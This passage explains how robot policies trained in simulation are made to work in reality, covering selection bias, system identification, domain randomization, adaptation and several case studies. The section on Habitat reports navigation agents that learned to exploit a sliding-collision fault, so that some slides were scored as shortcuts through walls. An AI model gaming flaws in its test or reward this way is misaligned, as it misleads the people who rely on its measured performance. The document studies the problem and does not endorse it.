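Selection can also inflate scores when the simulator has no glaring fault. Suppose that ten policies all have a real success rate of 60%. The simulator misjudges each one by a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The average of the ten simulated scores should be about 60%. But the highest of ten such draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

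$$60 + 1.54\times 5 \approx 67.7$$

An engineer who picks the top policy and reports its score will therefore overstate its success rate by nearly 8 points on average. With 1,000 policies, the expected best score would be about 76%. Training compares even more candidates, but the formula doesn't apply to it directly because many of them are nearly identical and share the same errors.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. Let $\theta$ be the policy's internal numbers and $\xi$ the simulator's settings, such as masses and friction. Nobody knows the real values of $\xi$, so the researchers describe them with a probability distribution. $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the policy's return under particular settings, and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ is its average return over $n$ simulators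 with randomly drawn settings. The bias is

$$b=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\right]-\max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]\ge 0$$

The left-hand term is the score that perfect training would reach on the sampled simulators. The right-hand term is the best average score a single policy could reach across all possible settings. The bias can't be negative, because the best score on a sample is at least as high as the score of any policy chosen in advance, including the one that is best across all settings. The bias shrinks as $n$ grows, because a policy can't be tailored as closely to many simulators as to one.

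Muratore and colleagues tested policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained in a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed all but two trials with the ball and every trial with the pole.

Engineers can estimate this bias without real trials by comparing policies trained on different samples of simulators. But the estimate is valid only if the real robot resembles a draw from the same distribution. If every simulator leaves out the same mechanism, the policy can still fail on the real robot even when the estimated bias is small.

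### Agents that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) measured how badly exploitation can distort a test. The researchers studied Habitat, a simulator of building interiors used for a 2019 navigation competition. Competitors' agents had to drive to a given point without a map, entirely in simulation.

The team trained nine agents that differed in their cameras and in the simulator settings used for training. It set up three layouts of cardboard obstacles in a real room, scanned each one in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each agent drove five routes three times in every layout, both in the real room and in Habitat. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, and the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

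In Habitat, with settings close to the competition's, nearly all the agents had success rates near 100%, but their real-world success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, where 1 would mean the two rise together in a straight line. The correlation was 0.60 for a score that also rewards short routes, but even on that score, nine of the 36 pairs of agents were in the wrong order in simulation.

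Much of the problem was how Habitat handled collisions. An agent that drove into a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes movement smoother for human players, but a real robot's bump sensors make it stop. Agents had learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its start and end points, so a slide around a corner could count as a shortcut through the wall.

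The researchers turned sliding off and tried 11 levels of random error in the simulated robot's movements. Simulation matched reality best with sliding off and no movement error. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the route score, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five. They didn't retrain any of the agents, so the whole improvement came from changing the test.

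Three of the agents show the difference clearly. Their route scores were almost identical with sliding on:

| Agent's camera and training | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off | Real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, trained without sliding | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Estimated depth, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Color, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The new correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine agents and room that they used for the reported result. This is the ten-policies problem again. Still, sliding was a real fault with an obvious fix, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

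Kadian and colleagues also found that their most accurate simulated test had no movement error, but the agent that did best in the real room had trained with the full amount. For all three kinds of camera, agents trained with full movement error did better in reality than agents trained with half. The researchers suspect that their model of the error didn't match the real robot. A mismatch would make a test less accurate, but training with the error could still teach an agent to recover when it ends up in the wrong place.

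The evidence that sliding harmed training is weaker. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously on real robots, but the three agents trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the route score in the real room, against 0.55 for the other six. Those three also trained without movement error, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sliding.

### What a second simulator adds

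Testing a policy in the simulator where it trained tends to overstate its performance, because the policy has already adapted to that simulator's errors. In the ten-policies example, the winner would score about 67.7% however often the engineer repeated the test, because the simulator would make the same error each time. The same policy would average 60% in another simulator with independent errors, or about 63.8% if the two simulators' errors had a correlation of 0.5. The second simulator is therefore useful because its errors are different, even if it is no more accurate.

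In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) tested this idea on 1,021 control programs for groups of small wheeled robots. Earlier studies had designed them all with the help of one simulator and then run them on real robots. Ligot and Birattari compared predictions from that design simulator with predictions from a modified version. Predictions were typically off by about 100% of the real score with the design simulator and about 50% with the modified one. Neither simulator was much better than chance for predicting which of two programs would perform better, with predictions correct 47% of the time for the design simulator and 54% for the modified one.

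The improvement came mostly from neural networks that an automatic search had evolved in the design simulator. The two simulators were about equally accurate for programs written by people or assembled automatically from ready-made behaviors. We would expect this if the networks had adapted most closely to the design simulator's errors.

The modified simulator predicted real performance better, but it was not measurably better for training. Ligot and Birattari tested whether it was simply more realistic by using each simulator to design new programs with two automatic methods. With one method, real performance was 29% below simulated performance for programs from the original simulator and 25% below for programs from the modified one. With the other method, the drops were 81% and 86%. Neither difference is larger than the uncertainty in the measurements.

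A second simulator can reveal overfitting even if it is closely related to the first. One of Truong and colleagues' policies, trained with leg physics in Habitat, succeeded in 49.8% of attempts there but only 22.3% in iGibson, a simulator that uses the same physics engine. Engineers can also train in several simulators, but they then need to hold one back for testing. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a humanoid robot in three simulators and tested them in a fourth, where the success rate was 52.8% higher than for a controller trained in only one.

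### What an error costs

In testing, a simulator error that affects every policy equally doesn't distort a comparison, but one that makes a bad policy look good is harmful, especially if the next step is to put the policy in a car. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark for world models used as test simulators, describes a case in which moving a basket made a policy's success rate collapse, while the world model still predicted a high one. An engineer who relied on that prediction would have approved a policy that fails when the basket is in a new place. Realistic images don't rule out such errors. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking a test simulator with paired simulated and real trials.

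In training, the harm from a simulator error depends on whether someone can find and correct it later. The wrong camera angles in Duckietown meant using 500 to 750 extra real samples, far fewer than the 8,000 or more that the simulator saved. But an error can do much more harm if the policy has learned to do something that breaks the robot on its first real attempt.

Errors can also spread further in training than in planning. The survey *Physical AI* compares these two uses of a world model. A robot can plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing one, or a policy can train on long sequences of predicted events, as in DreamerV3. A wrong prediction affects the next action in planning, but in training it also changes the policy and its estimates of future rewards. The survey concludes that policies trained this way still need testing on real experience, or on experience kept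 out of training.

The worst arrangement is to train and test a policy in the same simulator and skip real-world trials. If the simulator has no wet floors, the policy won't learn to walk on them, and the test won't reveal the problem.

### Solving a simulator or using it as a stand-in

A related confusion affects research on learning algorithms. The position paper *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, June 2026) separates two goals. Some researchers want to solve a simulator by finding the best policy for it, as in the game of Go or the design of a treatment plant. Others use a simulator as a stand-in for a system where an agent will learn while it works, such as a running plant.

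Someone using a simulator to find a good policy can run a thousand copies at once, return to any earlier moment and keep only the best policy found. An agent learning in a running plant can do none of this, and its mistakes cost money while it learns. Vandergrift and colleagues argue that experiments meant to represent such learning should follow the same restrictions. They showed that PQN, an algorithm known for its speed, learned a simple video game far more slowly with one copy of the game than with 128. In another experiment, an agent's performance collapsed late in training. This hardly matters if only the best saved version will be used, but it would matter a great deal if the agent were running a plant at the time.

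Tuning raises the same issue. Researchers typically try many settings for an algorithm, discard the bad runs and report the best. In a real plant, the bad runs would also count.

Sim-to-real transfer is another use of simulators, but Vandergrift and colleagues exclude it because the policy learns in the simulator and then works outside it. Their argument still applies to each stage separately. Training in simulation is a case of solving a simulator, so engineers should use parallel copies and resets freely. If the robot will keep learning after deployment, they should choose the algorithm for that stage from experiments that allowed no parallel copies or resets.

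Vandergrift and colleagues argue that a paper's context doesn't always make its goal clear, and give the example of Dreamer, which learned to play Minecraft. Dreamer learned its own model of the game for planning, which suggests that the game stood in for a world without a simulator, but it trained on 64 copies of the game at once. Their experiments are small, and they don't measure how often such ambiguity leads engineers to choose the wrong algorithm. The restriction to one copy is also too strict for a company with hundreds of identical robots, because the robots can gather experience in parallel, although the company can't return them to the moment before a crash.

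## How are models trained in simulation made to work in reality?

Engineers can make the simulator more accurate, which usually requires measurements from the real robot. They can also train the policy to tolerate the simulator's remaining errors, which may require no real measurements but takes more simulated training and often reduces performance somewhat. Aljalbout and colleagues call these approaches reducing the gap and overcoming it, and they include both in their recipe for successful transfer.

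### Fitting the simulator to the robot

System identification means fitting a simulator's parameters to measurements of the real system. An engineer runs a command replay and adjusts values such as mass, friction and delay until the simulated and real movements match as closely as possible. In symbols, the engineer looks for

$$\hat{\xi}=\arg\min_{\xi}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi)-s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2$$

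Here $\xi$ stands for the simulator's settings, $s_t^{\text{real}}$ is the recorded state at step $t$, and $s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi)$ is the simulated state after the same commands. The best settings, $\hat{\xi}$, minimize the average squared difference between the recorded and simulated states.

*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) describes a modern way to fit a simulator's settings to a real robot. The robot first records its movements under an existing policy. A program then tries many candidate settings in simulation and keeps the ones that best reproduce the recordings. Next, it chooses new commands that should reveal more about the settings. These are commands with high Fisher information, for which a small change in a setting would noticeably change the recorded movement. A robot that stands still, for example, reveals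 almost nothing about how hard it is to turn.

*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) uses a simulator that calculates how a small change to each setting would affect the mismatch between simulated and recorded movements. The program then adjusts the settings to reduce the mismatch, instead of trying out candidate values. This method needs only recorded movements, with no extra instruments on the motors.

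A more accurate simulator can help a policy work on a real robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at OpenAI sent the same commands to a real hand and a simulated one, and saw that the fingers moved differently. Some of the error came from the model's structure. The last two joints of each simulated finger bent by about the same amount, while on the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys, then fitted the model's remaining values to the recordings. In ten real trials each on a simplified cube with only two moving parts, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face rotations and one trained in the new simulator averaged 14.3. The team changed the structure and the values together, so the test can't separate their effects.

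A model that matches reality more closely overall doesn't always give better control. Aljalbout and colleagues describe research in which a model that was most accurate in situations close to high-scoring behavior worked better than one that was equally accurate everywhere. This makes sense because a good policy spends most of its time in those situations.

### Learning the simulator's error

Fitting the settings can't supply a mechanism that the simulator lacks. Shi, in *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a Stanford lecture, calls a wrong mass or friction value a parametric mismatch, and a missing effect, such as the complex airflow around a drone, a non-parametric one. For missing effects, engineers can train a neural network to predict the simulator's error and add the prediction to the simulator's output:

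$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,a_t)+r_{\phi}(s_t,a_t)$$

The simulator's prediction is $f_{\text{sim}}$, and $r_{\phi}$ is the network's correction, called a residual. Engineers subtract the simulator's prediction from each recorded step of the real robot and train the network to predict the difference. The policy then trains in the corrected simulator.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe residual models for the air forces on a fast quadrotor and for a soft arm powered by air pressure. Other researchers correct the commands instead of the predicted states. In one method, the policy trains in an ordinary simulator, and a network then converts each of the policy's actions into the command that would produce the intended movement on the real robot.

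Walking robots often use an actuator network, which predicts the torque that a real motor will deliver. Training one normally requires torque measurements, which many robots can't provide. Shi describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses reinforcement learning to find the torque corrections that make the simulated robot follow the real robot's recorded path.

Residual models are reliable only near the movements in their training data. A network trained on gentle flight may give a badly wrong correction in a sharp turn, and if that error makes sharp turns score well, training will favor them.

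### Rebuilding a real scene

Real-to-sim methods build a simulated scene from recordings of a real one. Software first reconstructs the shapes of the room and its objects from photographs taken at several angles, or uses a neural network to estimate an object's full shape from a single picture. It must then work out how the parts move and assign physical properties such as mass and friction. It also reproduces the scene's appearance so that a simulated camera can view it from new positions.

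An object's movement and physical properties are the hardest things to reproduce in simulation. A photograph of a closed cupboard shows its shape but not how the door opens or how stiff the hinge is. Recent methods use large pretrained models to infer the moving parts from pictures or video, but Aljalbout and colleagues consider the remaining gap large.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (July 2026) describes a commercial system of this kind, developed by SceniX, a robotics firm that had just joined the company. According to World Labs, the system records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task, and reconstructs them as an interactive simulation. It then varies the lighting, layout, clutter, physics and camera position to turn one task into thousands of versions. World Labs reports that robots learned complex manipulation tasks with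 no real-world training data and then worked reliably for hours.

"No real-world training data" refers only to the policy's training. The company still has to record the real task to build the simulation, so each new task requires real-world work, though this could be much less work than collecting enough demonstrations to train a policy directly.

### World models learned from video

A world model learns from recordings how materials behave, so it can simulate materials that are hard to describe with equations. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) built a separate world model for each of several tasks with a two-armed robot, including routing a rope through clips and sweeping a pile of small pieces into a tray.

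For each task, a person spent around six hours operating the robot through about 600 short episodes of varied movement. One network learned to compress each camera image into a small grid of numbers and turn the grid back into an image. Another learned to predict the next grid from the preceding ones and the robot's actions. To simulate a longer sequence, the system feeds each prediction back in as input for the next. A person can therefore operate a control device and watch predicted images of the robot picking up a mug, even when there is no mug on the real table.

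When a world model's predictions are fed back into it, small errors build up. To limit this, Wang and colleagues added a little noise to the earlier frames during training, so the network learned to continue from imperfect input. Their model ran stably for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second. They also trained four other world models on the same data and had each predict about 19 seconds of video. In some of these predictions, the robot drifted out of position, objects moved wrongly, or details disappeared. A physics engine can also make errors, such as getting an object's friction wrong, but it doesn't gradually lose parts of the object. The other models' failures are clear, though the comparison may favor the new model because the team used mostly default settings for the others.

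The team then trained imitation policies on 100 demonstrations per task, taken either from the world model or from the original environment, which was the real robot for all but one task. With a method called Diffusion Policy, the average task score was 87.9% using world-model demonstrations and 90.3% using those from the original environment. With another method, ACT, the averages were 76.2% and 73.6%, respectively. The gap was larger for π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, which scored 73.1% with world-model demonstrations and 88.8% with the original ones. Wang and colleagues call the two kinds of data comparable, which fits the results for Diffusion Policy and ACT better than those for π0.5. Each real-world result came from ten trials.

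The comparison also leaves out the recordings that trained the world model. For each real task, the team recorded 600 real episodes to train a model whose output replaced 100 real demonstrations. Varied movement is easier to record than skilled demonstrations, and one world model can generate any number of demonstrations. The method is therefore most worthwhile when a team will use the model many times, for example to test policies as well as train them.

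### Training on many simulators at once

Even a carefully fitted simulator will have errors, and domain randomization prepares the policy for them. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for its settings, and the policy has to do well on average:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]$$

As before, $\theta$ is the policy's internal numbers, and $J(\theta,\xi)$ is its return in a simulator with settings $\xi$. The engineer chooses the distribution $p(\xi)$, often by drawing each setting's value uniformly between a lower and an upper limit. If the real world behaves like one of the simulators in this range, training has already covered similar conditions.

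*Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025) gives typical ranges for a simulated four-legged robot. Friction varies from 0.7 to 1.3 times its normal value, motor strength varies by up to 10% either way, the robot carries up to 5 kilograms, and its commands arrive up to 15 milliseconds late. The simulator also pushes the robot at random.

Some of the earliest work varied only the appearance of simulated scenes, including one study that trained a drone's vision-based controller entirely on highly varied rendered scenes. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the physics instead. They trained a controller entirely in simulation to push an object to a target with a robot arm, and the controller performed about as well on the real arm.

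OpenAI's vision system shows how large the benefit can be. Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to estimate a cube's position and orientation from camera images:

| Training images | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, simulated | Position error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not randomized | 4.0° | 128.8° | 3.0 mm | 69.4 mm |
| Randomized | 6.5° | 7.8° | 2.6 mm | 6.5 mm |

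The training images varied randomly in lighting, camera position, materials and background, so the network couldn't rely on details specific to one set of rendered scenes. Without this randomization, the network estimated orientation more accurately in simulation but failed on real images.

### How wide the ranges should be

A policy trained to maximize its average score may become too cautious if the simulated conditions vary too widely. Suppose a robot can use a fast gait that scores 100 on an ordinary floor and 0 on a slippery one, or a crouched gait that scores 60 on both. If 20% of the simulated floors are slippery, the fast gait averages 80, so the policy learns to use it. If the engineer widens the friction range so that half the floors are slippery, the fast gait averages only 50, and the policy learns to crouch. On an ordinary floor in the real world, it then scores 40 points less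 than it would with the fast gait.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) compared methods for training a legged robot in simulation. The policy trained with the widest randomization ranges learned to walk on its knees to keep its center of mass low. It also crouched on the real robot, which was carrying 15 kilograms.

Ranges can also be too narrow. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tried three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid and measured how closely it kept to a commanded forward speed. The typical error was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ranges and 0.20 with ranges tuned to fall between the two. The ranges made little difference to sideways movement or turning.

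No formula gives the best randomization ranges, and *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* notes that nothing guarantees the real robot falls inside the ones chosen. Domain randomization can work without real data, but people often use real data to set the ranges. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) found that most successful projects up to then had done so. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) treats the ranges as something to optimize for real-world performance. A policy produced by many rounds of such tuning has benefited from real data, even though it hasn't trained on it directly.

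*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations of simulator settings can teach a policy the wrong behavior. For instance, if a simulator randomly picks a robot's mass and its resistance to turning independently, some of the simulated robots will be heavy but as easy to turn as light ones.

Wide ranges also make learning harder at the start, when the policy can't yet do the task in even one simulator. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) therefore starts training with no variation. The ranges grow by 1% of their final size each time the simulated robot finishes an episode without falling and stays close enough to its commanded speed, and shrink by the same amount each time it fails.

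### Policies that adapt

In the two-gait example, a policy that could detect which floor it was on would use the fast gait on ordinary floors and crouch on slippery ones. If half the floors were slippery, it would average 80, compared with 60 for a policy that always crouches. Shi compares plain domain randomization to robust control, an older branch of engineering that looks for one controller to suit all conditions, and compares a policy that detects the floor to adaptive control, where the controller changes with the conditions.

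A simulator stores the floor's friction as a number, but a real robot has no sensor for it. Teacher-student training is a common solution. A teacher policy first learns the task with access to exact values from the simulator, such as friction, contact forces and the shape of the ground. A student policy, the one used on the real robot, then learns to copy the teacher's actions using only what the robot can sense, usually including a short history of its movements.

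The student can't always copy the teacher. A teacher that knows where a hidden object is will reach straight for it and never demonstrate how to search. Some researchers therefore train the student with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, so that it can learn behavior the teacher never needed. Others skip the teacher and give the extra information only to the critic, a network that estimates future rewards during training and isn't needed afterward.

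Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for rapid motor adaptation, used a related method on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. They trained it in two phases:

1. In simulation, a network compressed 17 facts about the robot and its surroundings, including payload, friction and motor strength, into eight numbers. A walking policy learned to use these eight numbers together with the robot's sensor readings.
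2. An adaptation module, which is another network, learned to estimate the same eight numbers from the robot's last half second of movements and commands.

The module works because the robot's legs respond differently to the same command when the ground is slippery or the load is heavy. It doesn't need to identify the cause. Some combinations of settings have nearly the same effect, which is a problem for system identification. The module can represent such combinations with the same eight numbers because the robot should respond to them in the same way.

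Kumar and colleagues let the simulated robot walk using the module's estimates, which were poor at first, and trained the module on the stumbles that followed. Training it only on smooth walking would not have prepared it for the effects of its own errors. The walking policy took about 24 hours to train on a desktop computer, and the module took three more hours.

The team tested several methods in simulation with settings slightly beyond the training ranges:

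| Method | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true eight numbers | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Plain domain randomization | 62.4% |
| Policy given estimates of all 17 facts | 56.5% |

Estimating the 17 facts separately worked worse than estimating the eight numbers, and worse than estimating nothing. The adaptation module came within three points of a policy with perfect information.

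On the real robot, the same policy walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing, although the simulator had no soft ground or vegetation. It got down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts. It also performed much better than the same policy without the module, but this comparison is less informative than it sounds, because the walking policy had learned to rely on the eight numbers. A policy trained with plain domain randomization would be a fairer comparison, but the team didn't run one on the real robot, to avoid damaging the robot.

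### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI combined a fitted simulator, domain randomization and adaptation on a very large scale to get a single five-fingered robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software chose which faces to turn, so the policy only had to make the moves without dropping the cube.

In an earlier project, OpenAI had trained the hand to turn a block to requested orientations, and people had spent months adjusting the ranges manually. That policy averaged 18.8 successful turns out of a possible 50 on the real hand. When the team reran it for the 2019 study, it averaged 4.0, presumably because the hardware and software had changed since.

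The team replaced the hand-tuned ranges with automatic domain randomization, an algorithm that widens each range as the policy improves:

1. Start with a single simulator, using values measured on the real hand. Each range has zero width.
2. Pick one setting and fix it at its current lower or upper limit. Draw all the other settings at random from their ranges.
3. Run the policy and record the number of successes.
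4. After 240 such runs at that limit, take the average. If it is at least 20 successes, move the limit outward by a small step. If it is 10 or fewer, move it inward.
5. Repeat for other limits, while the policy keeps training on simulators drawn from the current ranges.

The ranges eventually became much wider than an engineer would likely choose. Gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although it is about 9.8 everywhere on Earth, and the cube's mass varied from 36 to 158 grams.

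In the fairest test, which used the block, one policy trained with the old hand-chosen ranges and another with automatic ranges. Both trained for about two weeks with the same network and computing power. The policy with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation, with 42.5 successes against 40.5, but the simulated test used the same ranges that policy had trained on. On the real hand, it averaged 2.7 successes per trial over ten trials, while the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. A longer run with wider automatic ranges reached 32.0 on the real hand, but it also used much more computing power, so the wider ranges can't account for all of the improvement.

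For the cube, the team used a standard competition scramble that needs 43 successful moves, counting both face turns and flips of the whole cube. Starting from a solved cube, the hand had to carry out the scramble, which is as hard as solving it. Each policy had ten trials:

| Policy | Average successful moves | At least half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
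| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months of training | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, most training | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy, face angles from cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first four rows, sensors inside a modified cube measured the angle of each face. The hand never completed the sequence using cameras alone. The best policy succeeded in two of ten trials (20%), which is consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. The test was hard, however, because it required 26 face turns, and almost every scrambled cube can be solved with fewer.

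Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. The policy accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

The team still did a lot of manual work after the algorithm began setting the randomization ranges. They rounded the edges of the simulated cube's pieces because perfectly square ones made the faces too hard to turn. They extended the rubber on the real fingertips and set the motors' torque limits by hand after automated methods worked less well. They changed the network and the simulator repeatedly while training continued. The study shows that randomization can make up for a rough model of the cube, but it doesn't show that an ordinary laboratory could repeat the result with few resources.

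OpenAI found good evidence that the policy used its memory of earlier moments to adapt. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds. When OpenAI erased the memory partway through, the next flips slowed down again. A separate network could also predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, and was right more than 80% of the time. It did little better than guessing for the cube's mass, which probably matters less for turning a face. Unlike Kumar and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't trained any part of the policy specifically to estimate these properties.

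### When randomization should work in theory

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved conditions under which domain randomization works without any real training data. In the simplest case, there are $M$ simulators, one of which matches the real world exactly, but nobody knows which. A task lasts $H$ steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. They measure the policy's loss against the best policy for the real world:

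$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\text{real}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

Both terms are real-world scores, so this differs from the performance gap between simulation and reality. The policy $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has the highest possible average score across the $M$ simulators, and its actions can depend on what has happened so far.

The central argument is short. Suppose that some policy loses at most $C$ points in every simulator, compared with the best policy for that simulator. Since $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has the highest average score, its average loss can't be more than $C$ either, and its losses across all $M$ simulators add up to at most $MC$. A loss is never negative, so its loss in any one simulator is at most $MC$. The real world matches one of them, so

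$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}})\le MC$$

It remains to find a policy with a small $C$. If the simulators differ clearly, the policy can spend its first steps on actions that would turn out differently in each one, rule out those that don't match, and then behave in the best way for the one that is left. When some simulators are too similar to tell apart, Chen and colleagues use a more complicated policy and obtain

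$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}})=O\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right)$$

The $O$ means that the formula leaves out a constant factor, and $D$ is an upper limit on the average number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other. If a task becomes 100 times longer, the limit on the total loss grows only about tenfold, so the limit on the loss per step falls to about a tenth.

The result depends on several assumptions:

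- **The real world is one of the simulators.** A simulator that leaves out cable twisting doesn't meet this condition, whatever its ranges.
- **The robot can always recover.** If a wrong action can break a finger, the robot can't safely experiment to find out which world it is in. Chen and colleagues show that the loss can then grow in proportion to $H$, which is as bad as possible.
- **The policy has memory.** Without it, the policy can't use what it has observed to work out which simulator matches.
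- **Training finds the best policy.** Real training algorithms offer no such guarantee, especially with wide ranges.

Most real projects draw settings from continuous ranges, so there are infinitely many possible simulators. The proof then also requires a reasonable chance of drawing a simulator close to the real world, and a policy score that changes only gradually among such simulators. The main part of the limit is divided by that chance. With ten independent settings, doubling the width of every range makes the chance 1,024 times smaller and the guarantee about 1,000 times weaker, which is another reason not to widen ranges needlessly.

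The formula is too loose to predict how well a particular robot will do. With 100 simulators and a $D$ of 10, it gives a loss larger than the maximum possible score until the task lasts more than about 100 million steps, or over 11 days at 100 steps per second, even ignoring the logarithm and the missing constant. The assumptions aren't necessary for success either, since Kumar and colleagues' robot walked through mud that its simulator couldn't represent. The theory is most useful for explaining why memory helps and why irreversible mistakes are dangerous.

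*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), which studies randomization informed by previously recorded data, also makes the first assumption, that some setting of the simulator reproduces the real world.

### Choosing among the methods

Aljalbout and colleagues recommend that engineers first build a simulator that includes everything relevant to the task, then reduce the reality gap as far as they can, and only then choose training methods to overcome what is left. After training, engineers should test the policy on the real robot, adjust the simulator and train again. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* similarly recommends identifying the simulator's settings first and randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty. For example, if engineers have measured a robot's mass to within 2%, they gain little by training the policy on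 masses that vary by 30%.

Engineers can take several useful steps before trying any of these methods. One is to give the policy depth images instead of color images, which usually narrows the gap because realistic color is harder to simulate. The retractor policy improved for a similar reason when the team blanked out everything except the instrument. Engineers can also run the same control software at the same rate in simulation and on the real robot, penalize jerky movements during training, and start the real robot at low speed.

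Beyond that, the right method depends on the kind of error and the real data available:

| Problem | Suitable method | Real data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics with uncertain values | System identification | Recorded movements | Wrong values can fit the recordings |
| An effect missing from the simulator | Residual model | Recordings that include the effect | Poor corrections outside the recordings |
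| A particular room or object | Real-to-sim | Scans or video, sometimes demonstrations | Hidden properties such as stiffness |
| Materials that are hard to model | World model | Hours of video with the robot's actions | Implausible predictions |
| Values that remain uncertain | Domain randomization | None, though real data helps set the ranges | Overcautious behavior |
| Conditions that change during use | Adaptation or teacher-student training | None | Conditions unlike any in training |

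*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) groups the methods by whether they change what the policy observes, the actions it can take, how the simulated world responds, or the reward. This grouping is useful to someone who has already traced a failure to one of these parts.

Published comparisons are a weak guide to which method is best, because they usually come from the inventors of one of the methods. Rapid motor adaptation clearly beat plain randomization in simulations by Kumar and colleagues, who invented it. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, rapid motor adaptation kept the real robot balanced under a heavy load, but the robot held a cautious posture and made larger errors than it did with the paper's own method, which adapts the policy using a model of the robot's movements learned from data. Both results could be correct, since the second study used wide randomization ranges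 and a different robot.

Recent systems increasingly combine these methods. World Labs uses real-to-sim to reconstruct a real task, then randomizes the simulation within ranges centered on that reconstruction. Teams that also have real demonstrations can train on a mix of real and simulated ones, which is called co-training.

For a first project with a walking robot, a sensible plan would be to measure the motors and delays, randomize moderately around those measurements, and give the policy a short memory, then test it with simulator settings held back from training before trying the real robot. If the robot still fails because the simulator lacks a mechanism, such as the damper in the kitchen drawer, adding that mechanism is better than widening all the ranges. Widening them takes only a few minutes to set up, but wider friction ranges may just produce a policy that pulls every drawer too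 cautiously.

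## Which robot skills can be learned in simulation?

Training in simulation alone has worked best for walking. Legged robots now climb stairs and cross gaps using policies trained without real data. Policies for handling objects have had more mixed results, although the best improved a great deal in 2026.

### Flight and walking

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that navigates using only onboard sensors. Swift raced three human champions, two of them world champions in international leagues, and won several races against each. It learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, but the team also used data from the physical world. Air forces on a drone near its physical limits are hard to simulate without real flight data.

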